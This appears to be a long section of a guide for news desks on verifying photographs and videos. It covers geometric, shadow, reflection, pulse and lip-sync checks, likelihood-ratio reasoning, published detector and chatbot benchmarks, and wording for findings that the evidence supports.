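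Edges that are parallel in the scene and run away from the camera, such as rails or rows of floor tiles, must meet at one vanishing point. Marked lines never meet perfectly, so Farid gives a formula for the point v that fits them best:

v = (Σ nᵢnᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ nᵢnᵢᵀpᵢ

Here pᵢ is any point on line i, and nᵢ is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The formula finds the point with the smallest total of squared distances to all the lines. In a photograph of a corridor, suppose the centre line of the floor lies at x = 1,000, a handrail at camera height lies at y = 500, and the edge of the ceiling follows x − y = 506. The best point is (1,001.5, 498.5), which lies 1.5, 1.5 and 2.1 pixels from the three lines. Misses this small are ordinary marking error. If the edge of a noticeboard on the wall missed the point by 200 pixels, the examiner would need to find another explanation.

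The noticeboard may simply hang crooked. A car parked at an angle also has its own vanishing point. But if the car stands on the same level ground as the rest of the scene, its horizontal edges must still converge on the same horizon line. A car pasted in from a photo taken from a higher viewpoint will usually break that rule.

A flat mirror adds a similar constraint. In the scene, the lines that join each point to its reflection are all at right angles to the mirror and so parallel to each other, which means that in the photograph they must meet at one point. An examiner can join a person's ear, elbow and shoe to their reflections and see whether the lines do meet. This test does not work for curved glass or rippling water.

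### Whether recent generators still break the rules

In 2022, image generators often broke the rules of shadows, perspective and reflection. Farid tested 25 pictures of cubes on a sunny pavement from OpenAI's DALL·E 2, and none had shadows consistent with a single light source. In 25 kitchens, the floor tiles converged correctly to within a few pixels, but the perspective of the worktops did not match. Of 25 pictures of a toy dinosaur at a mirror, 22 had a reflection that obviously did not belong to the scene. In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers that were given only lines, perspective or the outlines of objects and shadows. The classifiers distinguished photographs from generated pictures with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.97.

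The rule that AI-generated photos lack coherent vanishing points, as stated in PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025), is now too strong. *ControlVP* (Okumura, Shiohara and Yamasaki, 2025) does show buildings with inconsistent vanishing points, but they come from DALL·E 3, Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 2.1, which are all several generations old. The paper also presents a tool that corrects the error once a user draws the right outlines.

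Shadows in AI-edited images have improved most clearly. *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* (Küchler, Feiden and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI editors on 1,000 pairs of indoor photographs, one with a lamp on and one with it off. Each editor was given one picture from each pair, and its output was compared with the other. The researchers call the best editors remarkably consistent with real physics. Google's Nano Banana 2 even added the shadow of a dove in flight. All six made larger errors in dimly lit areas, and some left traces of light that should have disappeared. When asked to turn a lamp off, Flux 2 Max kept the staircase shadows that the lamp had cast. The researchers scored brightness pixel by pixel and dropped each model's worst fifth of pictures, so the study did not measure how often lines drawn from shadows through the objects casting them would fail to meet.

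Morita and colleagues removed an object's shadow and asked the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext to draw a new one, without specifying where. Annotators judged the shadow's direction correct in 85.9% of scenes. A direction that looks right can still be ten degrees off, and a test with 50 constraints would often catch that error.

Mirrors remain the weakest point for AI image editors. In *Fill My Mirror* (Basson, Vainer and colleagues, 2026), FLUX.1 Fill and Qwen-Image-Edit filled mirrors with reflections that looked pleasing but did not line up with the room. However, an examiner can check only part of a reflection. In the computer-made scenes of the paper's main test, the visible part of the room determined only 15% of the mirror's pixels on average. The rest showed things behind or beside the camera, which could be anything.

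An impossible shadow or reflection is still good evidence of alteration, but a correct one is less useful each year for judging whether AI made the picture. Correct shadows and reflections are also almost no help in ruling out a changed face or slogan, because such an edit leaves the real room and its shadows in place. Shadow and reflection tests are well suited to checking claims that someone added a person or an object.

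### Comparing a speaker with their own footage

A clip of a well-known speaker can also be compared with authentic footage of the same person. This footage is a reference for the person, so it does not need to show the event in the suspect clip.

Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes*, built such a model after a false video of the Ukrainian president surrendering appeared that March. They collected 506 minutes of him in four settings: public addresses, press briefings, a bunker and an armchair. Their software works in four steps:

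1. **Measure the movement.** In every frame it records 20 features of the face and head, such as a raised brow, a nod or the opening of the mouth, and 12 positions of the shoulders, elbows and wrists.
2. **Compare the features in pairs.** For each ten-second clip it calculates how closely each of the 32 features moves with each other one, which gives 496 correlations.
3. **Learn what is normal.** A classifier draws a boundary around the correlations from genuine clips. It needs no fakes to do so.
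4. **Score the suspect clip.** If its correlations fall outside the boundary, the software reports that the person does not move like Zelenskyy.

Suppose a speaker's head tilts by 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0 degrees in five frames while his hand is at heights of 10, 14, 18, 14 and 10 centimetres. The two rise and fall together, and their correlation is 1. If an impersonator nods the same way but his hand is at 14, 10, 14, 18 and 14 centimetres, the correlation is 0. For Zelenskyy, the most distinctive correlations were between nodding and arm movement.

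The table shows the share of ten-second clips that each version of the model classified correctly.

| Features used | Real Zelenskyy | Other world leaders | Commissioned lip-sync fakes | The fake from March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and head | 94.7% | 91.7% | 17.4% | 83.9% |
| Arms and hands | 95.0% | 77.4% | 12.1% | 33.3% |
| Both | 97.1% | 100% | 94.9% | 100% |

A leading general deepfake detector correctly classified only 1.7% of the March fake. But the two fake columns are based on three minutes of video in total. The increase from 17% and 12% to 95% on lip-sync fakes is also surprising, because such fakes usually keep the speaker's real head and hand movements.

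The figure for the real Zelenskyy is probably too high for new footage, because Boháček and Farid cut the video into overlapping clips and assigned them at random to training and testing. They describe a five-second overlap, which would give about 6,000 clips, but they report 157,752, which implies a new clip every fifth of a second. With either overlap, test clips shared much of their footage with training clips. Even at 97.1%, the model would wrongly flag about one of the 30 separate clips in a genuine five-minute address, so an examiner should look for mismatches that persist throughout the video.

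A later version, *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, adds the voice and again uses several hours of authentic video. Few people besides heads of state, ministers and broadcasters have that much footage available. They also tend to appear in a few repeated settings, and mannerisms change with the occasion, so a model trained on formal speeches may wrongly flag a genuine video of the same person joking in a car. An injured arm or a teleprompter could cause the same error.

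Newer methods need less footage of the person being checked. *CUPID* (2026) learns from real videos of many people how individuals differ, then measures how close the suspect clip is to a set of reference videos of one person. *MOTIF* (2026) takes the same approach and uses no footage of that person in training. The earlier *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior* (2020) compares the face and the behaviour separately, because in a face swap the face may match a politician while the movements match someone else.

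Models that compare a person's movements with their other footage all need some authentic video of that person. There may be none for a bystander filmed once at a protest, and finding the bystander or another witness will usually settle more than a model could. If a model finds a match, the examiner can say that the movements resemble those in the speaker's other footage, but the match does not rule out a replaced voice, a misleading cut or a false date.

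### Reading a pulse from the skin

Each heartbeat pushes more blood into the skin, so the skin absorbs slightly more light. The change is too small to see, but a program can average the colour of a whole cheek in every frame. If noise changes each pixel by about 4 brightness levels and the cheek covers 10,000 pixels, the average varies by only about 0.04 levels, so a 0.2-level change from the pulse is detectable. Twelve regular peaks in ten seconds of video mean a heart rate of 72 beats a minute.

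Researchers expected face swaps to destroy the pulse signal, so *pyVHR*, a toolkit for reading pulses from video, includes deepfake detection among its uses. The detector FakeCatcher relied on a related finding, that synthetic faces preserve the signal poorly across the face and over time, according to *A Review of Image Processing Techniques for Deepfakes*. Research on face-recognition systems had already hinted at a problem. *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Facial Recognition with RGB Cameras* notes that a good recording of a real face also shows a pulse when replayed to the camera.

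In 2025 Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues showed in *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* that recent deepfakes can carry a heartbeat. The pulse came unintentionally from the driving video, the real footage whose expressions and movements the fake copies, because the software also reproduced its faint colour changes.

Finding a pulse is therefore no evidence that a face is real. Comparing the face with the neck may not help either, because in a face swap both can show the pulse of the person who was filmed. A missing pulse is not strong evidence of a fake, since poor light, make-up, movement and video compression can all hide the pulse in genuine footage. Seibold and colleagues suggest examining how blood flow varies across the face, which a fake may copy less faithfully than the overall pulse rate. Until someone tests that on compressed news video, a news desk has no reason to use pulse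 detection in a verdict.

### Matching mouth shapes to sounds

Speakers close their lips to say M, B and P. An examiner can pick out the words that contain these sounds, step through the video frame by frame and check whether the lips meet. At 25 frames a second, a closure lasting a tenth of a second fills two or three frames. The closure can disappear in a copy that repeats or drops frames, so the examiner needs the smoothest version available.

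The pattern of errors matters more than any single one. Suppose a statement contains ten sounds that require closed lips. If the lips close for all ten, but always three frames late, the sound is probably out of step with the picture, as often happens in livestreams and re-uploads. If they close on time for four and stay open for six, dubbing could explain the errors but a delay could not, so the examiner should find out whether the clip is a translation. A speaker who mumbles may also leave a gap between the lips, and genuine footage of the same person shows how firmly they normally close them.

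As with the pulse, newer fakes can pass this check. *Deepfake forensics analysis* lists synchronization errors among seven kinds of fault that reveal deepfakes, but developers now train their tools to avoid them. Wav2Lip, a widely used lip-sync tool from 2020, was trained to produce lip movements that a second network judged to match the sound. Good agreement between mouth and voice is therefore weak evidence that a clip is real. If the lips are repeatedly open on M, B and P in a sharp copy with steady timing and no dubbing, there is still good reason to suspect that someone replaced the words, and to look for a recording of the speech from another camera.

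## Turn the results into a finding

The examiner may now have a block grid that breaks around one figure, a detector score of 0.9, consistent shadows and a search that found no earlier version. The editor needs a decision and a sentence to publish. To provide both, the examiner has to work out how much each result changes the probability that someone altered the picture.

### Why a score is not the probability of a fake

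Suppose 1,000 pictures reach a news desk and someone has altered 20 of them. A tool with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flags 18 of the altered pictures and 98 of the 980 authentic ones. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, about 16%, are right. It passes 2 altered pictures and 882 authentic ones, so about 0.2% of the pictures it passes are altered.

The likelihood ratio separates what the tool contributes from what the desk knew before. It is the probability of a result if someone altered the picture, divided by its probability if nobody did. For an alarm from this tool it is 90% / 10% = 9. The examiner multiplies the odds before the test by this ratio:

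odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds before the test are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 49, which is a probability of 16%, as before. For a pass, the ratio is 10% / 90%, or one ninth.

| Share of altered pictures before the test | After an alarm | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

The last row shows why scores are misleading. Developers often test a tool on equal numbers of real and fake pictures. If 90% of the test pictures that score 0.9 are fake, the developer can fairly describe that score as a 90% probability that a picture is fake. On a news desk where 2% of pictures are fake, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 16%.

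Some detectors' scores measure the tool's confidence in its own verdict, not the probability that the picture is fake. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) note in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* that Bitmind, a free detector, scores pictures this way. So a high Bitmind score can mean that the tool is confident the picture is real.

A desk can estimate its starting share from a log of past checks, then adjust it for the source. The share is low for a photograph from a known agency photographer and higher for one from a week-old anonymous account during a war. The estimate will be rough, so it helps to repeat the calculation with two or three starting shares. If the conclusion changes, the tool's result is not enough to settle the question.

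### Why two tools may count as one

If two tests make independent errors, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two alarms with a ratio of 9 each give a combined ratio of 81, which raises the probability of manipulation from 2% to 62%.

Tools that rely on the same trace tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the second tool also flags 80% of the authentic pictures that the first one wrongly flags, because heavy compression causes false alarms in both, and 95% of the altered pictures that the first one catches. After the first alarm, a second alarm has a ratio of only 95% / 80%, or about 1.2. The two alarms together have a ratio of 10.7 and raise the probability that the picture was altered to 18%, hardly more than one alarm alone.

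*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes an ensemble of five detectors of AI-generated images, three of which rely on fine high-frequency traces. The ensemble misjudged 106 of 2,000 pictures, and those 106 were more heavily compressed than the rest, with a median of 0.26 bytes per pixel against 0.36. When a news desk counts votes among such detectors, the votes of those three are partly based on the same evidence.

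A block-grid test and a shadow test are closer to independent, because saving an image as a JPEG cannot move a shadow. Before multiplying likelihood ratios, the examiner should ask whether one innocent cause, such as a phone filter or an upload, could have produced both positive results.

### Five detectors on war photographs

In late April and early May 2026, the media-rating company NewsGuard tested five commercial detectors on 15 authentic photographs related to the US–Iran war. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) also reports results for two edited versions of each photograph. For the light edit, an AI tool improved the lighting and blurred the background. For the heavy edit, it changed the photograph's meaning, for instance by making a ship sink. The table gives the number of pictures, out of 15, that each detector called AI-generated.

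| Detector | Authentic | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

NewsGuard gives Hive's result on heavy edits both as nine pictures and as 73%, which would be eleven.

The false-alarm rates were 40%, 20%, 6.7%, 0% and 0%, but 15 pictures are too few to estimate them precisely. A detector that wrongly flags 18% of such photographs would still raise no alarms in a set of 15 about one time in 20 (0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05), so Hive's true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 18%. To show that a tool's rate is below 3%, a desk needs about 100 authentic pictures with no false alarms.

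The meaning of a flag also depends on which innocent explanation it is weighed against. ScamAI flagged heavily edited pictures twice as often as untouched ones, so its flag is weak evidence that someone used AI to change a picture's meaning. If the alternative is that someone only improved the lighting, the ratio is 12 to 14, or 0.86, and the flag slightly favours the innocent explanation. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that the model classifies a real picture with an AI filter as manipulated. The same ratio is about 1.2 for AI or Not and ZeroGPT. None of the three tools can distinguish edits that change a picture's meaning from edits that improve its lighting.

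Hive and Sightengine raised fewer false alarms but missed more real changes. Sightengine flagged none of the authentic pictures but missed ten of the 15 heavily edited ones, so when it doesn't flag a picture, the odds of a heavy edit fall by only a third. Its founder said the base model is meant to detect wholly generated and heavily edited images, and that the company sells other models for lighter edits. NewsGuard used each company's free or cheapest model.

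At least one of the five detectors disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 pictures. Because the detectors differ so much in what they classify as AI, a majority vote would mostly reflect which products the desk chose.

For *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, published in early 2026, New York Times reporters ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. The tools did better on real images than on fake ones. Most missed AI edits to real photographs, including the White House picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong crying. The article does not include error rates for each tool.

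NewsGuard's five detectors correctly passed 87% of the authentic photographs and caught about 75% of the heavy edits. They did better on real pictures, as the newspaper also found, although NewsGuard's headline stresses false alarms. Individual tools differ far more than these averages suggest.

### Six free tools with opposite faults

Rettinger and colleagues compared two kinds of free tool. Forensic viewers such as InVID WeVerify display error level analysis, noise maps and similar tests for a person to interpret. AI classifiers return a verdict and a score. Two investigators with law-enforcement experience ran the viewers on 63 fake and 37 real pictures, and the classifiers on a different set of 90 fake and 60 real pictures. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

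| Tool | Fakes caught | Real pictures passed | An alarm multiplies the odds by | A pass divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically (viewer) | 83% | 70% | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| FotoForensics (viewer) | 84% | 57% | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| InVID WeVerify (viewer) | 87% | 38% | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| FaceOnLive (classifier) | 70% | 92% | 8.4 | 3.1 |
| Bitmind (classifier) | 52% | 92% | 6.3 | 1.9 |
| DecopyAI (classifier) | 48% | 93% | 7.2 | 1.8 |

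Signs of manipulation in InVID WeVerify's maps are almost worthless as evidence here, because the investigators also saw them in 62% of the real pictures. About half of the real pictures in that set had harmless edits such as cropping or brightening, as most news photographs do. The rates depend on the investigators as well as the software, so a less experienced user could do worse.

Tests that react to the same trace can raise the same false alarm. On a genuine photograph of a strongly coloured object in front of a contrasting background, error level analysis and four compression tests all marked overlapping areas. InVID WeVerify's documentation advises users to rely on agreement between its tests, but these five react to compression, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent tests.

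Which fakes the classifiers missed depended on the generator. All three classifiers missed all ten pictures made with HeyGen, a commercial avatar service. Rettinger and colleagues suggest screening pictures with classifiers first, then examining the flagged ones with forensic viewers. Taken literally, this would discard 30% to 52% of the fakes before the forensic examination. A news desk should choose pictures for close examination by how much harm they could do, whatever the classifier's score.

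One investigator also judged the second set by eye, without knowing the answers, and was right on 94% of the pictures, taking an average of 43 seconds on each. When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97% of the time. That figure comes from one experienced person and a set in which 60% of the pictures were fake. Most of the fakes were also small files, unlike most of the real pictures, and this may have helped.

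The study provides little evidence about ordinary splices because most of its fakes were wholly generated. The paper also gives the number of conventionally altered pictures as 10 in one place and 19 in another.

### High accuracy that means nothing

In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) tested 36 commercial detectors, chatbot models and open-source detectors on 100 difficult pictures, 79 of them fake. The fakes include face swaps, video stills and AI edits of real photographs. A program that labels every picture fake would be 79% accurate on this set, with an F1 of 0.88.

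One chatbot model, GLM-5.2, came close to doing that. It caught 71 fakes, missed 8 and wrongly flagged all 21 real pictures, so its accuracy was 71% and its F1 was 0.83. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore rank the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of fakes caught and missed, and TN and FP are the numbers of real pictures passed and wrongly flagged. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores about 0. GLM-5.2 scores (71 × 0 − 21 × 8) / 1,105, or −0.15.

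| Model | Fakes caught | Real pictures passed | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 86% | 0.88 |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 90% | 0.65 |
| Gemini | 52% | 95% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 100% | 0.32 |
| Hive | 30% | 100% | 0.29 |
| Sightengine | 25% | 100% | 0.26 |
| GPT | 23% | 90% | 0.14 |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 0% | −0.15 |

Neural Defend, the winner, was right in 96% of its alarms on this set. But its likelihood ratio for an alarm is about 7, so if only 2% of a news desk's pictures are altered, about 12% of the detector's alarms there will be right.

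Hive usually scored fakes higher than real pictures (its AUC was 0.90), but 70% of the fakes scored below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 was too high. A Hive score of 0.3 is therefore not necessarily evidence that a picture is real.

A desk can find out what such a score means by testing the tool on pictures whose history the desk knows. If 20 of 50 altered pictures score 0.3 or more, but only 2 of 100 authentic ones do, a score in that range has a ratio of 40% / 2% = 20. The test pictures should come from the same platforms as the suspect copies. The desk has to repeat the trial whenever the company updates its model, which Lin and colleagues say commercial vendors typically do regularly.

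The VendorBench figures are rough too. The test included only 21 real pictures, and 78 of its 100 pictures measured 256 pixels or less on the longer side, far smaller than most news photographs.

### Chatbots as examiners

Chatbots tend to call altered photographs authentic. *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (2025) reports a test in which general models sorted pictures into authentic, synthetic and tampered. GPT-5 recognised 96% of the authentic pictures, but only 22% of the synthetic ones and 15% of the tampered ones. Only 38% of the pictures it called authentic were authentic. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 4% of the tampered pictures. Newer models may do better, but a news desk should see a chatbot's error rates on altered photographs before giving any weight to its verdict that a picture is authentic.

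Chatbots may also fail to recognise their own output, as ChatGPT did in the *New York Times* tests with an image it had created moments before. They are more useful for reading signs, listing objects to check or suggesting search terms, because a person can verify each answer. Gemini's contradictory answers about the Levy Armstrong picture showed that a chatbot's assessment also has to be kept separate from a watermark check.

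A newer approach gives the language model several forensic tools and asks it to weigh their results. Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, built such a system from seven detectors, including TruFor. It works in three stages:

1. **Run every detector.** Each one returns a score, and three also return a map.
2. **Check each result separately.** A language model reads the picture, the result and a short card stating what the detector is for. It discards results that do not apply, such as a face-swap score for a picture without a face.
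3. **Judge what is left.** Another language model compares the remaining results with the picture, resolves conflicts and names the detector that decided the case.

The researchers tested this on 100 authentic and 100 manipulated pictures from collections that none of the detectors had seen.

| How the results were combined | Manipulated pictures caught | Authentic pictures passed |
|---|---|---|
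| Fixed rule, no language model | 100% | 7% |
| One Gemma 4 model does everything | 96% | 37% |
| Separate checks, Gemma 4 as judge | 95% | 47% |
| Separate checks, GPT-5 as judge | 86% | 82% |

The fixed rule flags a picture whenever any of the seven detectors does, so their false alarms add up. It wrongly flagged 93% of the authentic pictures, because detectors often raise alarms on pictures they were not built for. Its alarms have a likelihood ratio of 1.08, so they are almost no evidence that a picture was manipulated.

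With GPT-5 as judge, the system flags 86% of altered pictures and 18% of authentic ones, a ratio of nearly 5. That is high enough to help decide which pictures to examine, but too low for a verdict. If 20 of 1,000 pictures are altered, the system will flag about 17 of those and 176 authentic ones. It also named a detector suited to the actual kind of manipulation for only 72 of the 100 manipulated pictures. About 14 of its 86 correct alarms therefore rested on the wrong evidence, and an examiner who published the system's reason in those cases would have been wrong about it.

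*FACT* (2026) presents an agent that learns which of five detectors and several signal measurements to use for each picture suspected of being AI-generated. *EviScene* (2026) describes an agent that searches the web to check the facts of a scene. Its instructions describe reverse-image results as "unverified candidates, not proof of a match", which is a sound rule for people too.

### Where tools fail outside well-resourced newsrooms

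Published error rates mostly come from tests on clear files and well-known faces. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, draws on interviews with fact-checkers and forensic experts, and on cases that WITNESS's rapid-response service handled between March 2023 and April 2025.

In a case from Ghana, a politician's darker skin and heavy video compression hindered the analysis. Experts who looked at the data behind popular detectors found mostly white faces, and videos of other people were more likely to be labelled fake. An alarm is therefore weaker evidence for some groups than for others. If a tool catches 90% of fakes in two groups but wrongly flags 10% of genuine videos in one and 30% in the other, the ratio of correct to false alarm rates is 9 for the first group and 3 for the second, although the score on the screen looks the same. A newsroom in Accra should test a detector on genuine footage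 of Ghanaian politicians before using it on a suspect clip.

In Mexico, journalists put an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors and got conflicting results, and one detector flagged the original as manipulated. WITNESS's experts, who have better tools, established that the suspect picture was manipulated. A video supposedly showing the Philippine president using cocaine was too low in quality for the detectors to analyse. A local journalist in Venezuela could not use a speaker's own footage for comparison because too little existed.

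Cost and skill limit who can use the better tools. Some charge for each check, and researchers noticed that free services tend to become expensive once they have many users. One voice tool required users to know the programming language Python. A small newsroom may therefore have only the free tools with the high error rates above. If so, it should rely more on searching for earlier versions and finding witnesses, which need no detector.

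The service also had to defend a genuine video of a speech by a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana, who had dismissed the video as a deepfake. The experts concluded that it was authentic but had trouble providing evidence that nobody had altered it.

### Compare two explanations

Forensic laboratories can report such evidence without overstating it. ENFSI (2024), the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, asks examiners to weigh their findings against competing propositions and assign a likelihood ratio. According to slides published by NIST, the US standards agency, the examiner assesses the value of the findings and gives no opinion on the propositions. The court combines the findings with everything else it knows.

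In a newsroom, the editor takes the court's role. The examiner might report, "This result is about nine times more probable if someone added the man than if he was in the scene." Shortening this to "There is a 90% chance that someone added the man" would be a mistake, because that is true only if both explanations were equally likely at the start.

The two explanations should fit the case. When the whole-image score is high, the useful alternative is often that someone brightened or sharpened a genuine photograph with AI. When the image contains a separate block grid, the alternative may be that a broadcaster pasted the photograph into a graphic. A result that is equally probable under both explanations cannot help decide between them, however high the score.

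Many tests in this field have no reliable published ratio for the kind of file in hand. The examiner should then describe the evidence in words and explain what limits it, rather than invent a number. But Champod (2016) warns that without common criteria, examiners can turn the same findings into "drastically different messages", and gives "match and consistent with" as an example of wording that people misinterpret. For example, calling a heat map "consistent with manipulation" can mislead readers if foliage may explain the map equally well.

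### Weigh the two mistakes

An editor can wrongly publish an altered picture or wrongly discredit a genuine one. Let p be the probability that someone altered the picture in a way that matters. Calling it fake is justified only if

p > D / (D + S)

where D is the harm of discrediting a genuine picture and S is the harm of staying silent about a fake. If D is nine times S, p has to exceed 90%. Publishing the picture as genuine is justified only if

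p < V / (V + F)

where V is the loss from holding back a genuine picture and F is the harm of publishing a fake. If F is 19 times V, p has to be below 5%. Between 5% and 90% the desk should do neither and keep checking. The weights are a matter of editorial judgement, but the calculation shows why one alarm rarely settles anything. Raising a starting share of 2% to 90% takes a likelihood ratio of 441.

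A published fake can do immediate harm. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter and caused a dip in the stock market. Columbia Journalism Review's *Do AI Detection Tools Work?* (2025) reports that accounts posting news and financial updates to large audiences shared the picture, then deleted their posts after the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

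Holding back an unverified accusation is safer than publishing it with a warning, because the warning does not remove the harm. In January 2024 a recording appeared to capture a Baltimore-area school principal making racist remarks. Several local outlets reported that it was unverified but still interviewed parents about it, and the principal received death threats. The recording was an AI voice clone, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025).

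A false alarm can do lasting damage. In 2026 Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself at a café to counter false claims that he had been killed or maimed. Users shared a Hive result that gave the video a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated and used it as proof of his death. Other pictures of the café confirmed the video was genuine. Blachez and colleagues suggest that a filter or light edit had blurred the background and caused the false alarm.

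A fake explosion in Washington is easy to refute because the fire department can go and look, but there may be no one left to confirm that a picture of an atrocity is genuine. When a photograph of a charred body circulated at the start of the Israel–Hamas war in 2023, some observers dismissed it as AI-generated. Several experts said it was probably real, but by then the doubts had spread widely, according to the *New York Times*. D should therefore be very high when a genuine picture may be the only evidence of a crime.

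*Columbia Journalism Review*'s 2025 guide describes an experiment at the University of Mississippi in which journalists sometimes relied too heavily on detectors, especially when the result matched their first impression or other checks were inconclusive. The examiner should therefore write down the results of the searches and scene checks before looking at any detector score.

### Sentences the evidence supports

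The table gives wording for four common outcomes. Each sentence describes the copy the desk examined and stops where the evidence does.

| Outcome | A sentence the desk can publish | A claim to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| A located splice | "The man on the right has a different compression history from the rest of the photograph. Someone very probably added him." | "The protest never happened." |
| An unexplained high score | "A detector flagged this picture, but it also flags genuine photographs that someone has sharpened with AI. We have not established whether anyone changed the scene." | "The picture is 93% fake." |
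| Conflicting tools | "Two detectors gave opposite results, and we could not find out why. We are not relying on either." | "Most detectors say it is real." |
| No trace found | "We found no sign of alteration in a copy downloaded from a social network. Our tests can miss small edits in such copies." | "Experts have proved the picture authentic." |

The first sentence needs more evidence than a bright patch on a heat map. "Very probably" is fair if the mark follows the man's outline, a compression test the examiner can explain finds the same boundary, and the desk has ruled out a caption, a blur and a collage as the cause. If only a localiser marks the man, the desk can write that software marked the area and that the desk is still checking. Even proof of a splice doesn't establish who made it or why, which is why AP wrote of the Princess of Wales photograph only that the source appeared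 to have manipulated it.

If a high score is unexplained, the desk should ask the sender for the unprocessed file, because comparing the two images can distinguish sharpening from invented detail. If nobody can supply the file, the score stays unexplained. Publishing the percentage would not help readers, since it does not show which part of the picture changed or whether the change matters.

When tools give conflicting results, the examiner should first check whether each result applies. A low score from a face-swap detector does not contradict a localiser's mark on a street sign, because the tools test for different things. If two tools for the same kind of edit disagree on the same file, Rettinger and colleagues recommend passing the case on for further review. When several detectors gave conflicting results in one WITNESS case, the team traced related accounts and images in a similar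 style and concluded that the picture was authentic.

"No trace found" can mean two things, and readers need to know which. If the tests ran on a good file and found nothing, the desk can name the kinds of edit they usually catch. Even after thorough work, SWGDE allows examiners to conclude only that manipulation is unlikely. If the file was too small or too compressed to test, the desk should write, "The copy is too poor for our tests to show whether anyone altered it."

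The published explanation should name the tools, their known limits and the meaning of any confidence level, as the Reuters Institute article advises. Rettinger and colleagues say it should also explain the role of human judgement and treat each result as valid for the date of the test, because companies update their models. A short note is enough: "We ran the tool on 3 December on a copy from Telegram. In our own trial it wrongly flagged 4 of 100 genuine photographs from that platform."

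A desk should also be ready to revise its finding. After the explosion at Al-Ahli Arab Hospital in Gaza in October 2023, visual investigations by major newsrooms and independent groups contradicted one another, and several outlets later published amendments or editors' notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes* describes how the episode damaged trust in visual investigations, which readers may have expected to give indisputable answers. A later correction will be easier to understand if the first report states what would change the conclusion, such as access to the original file.
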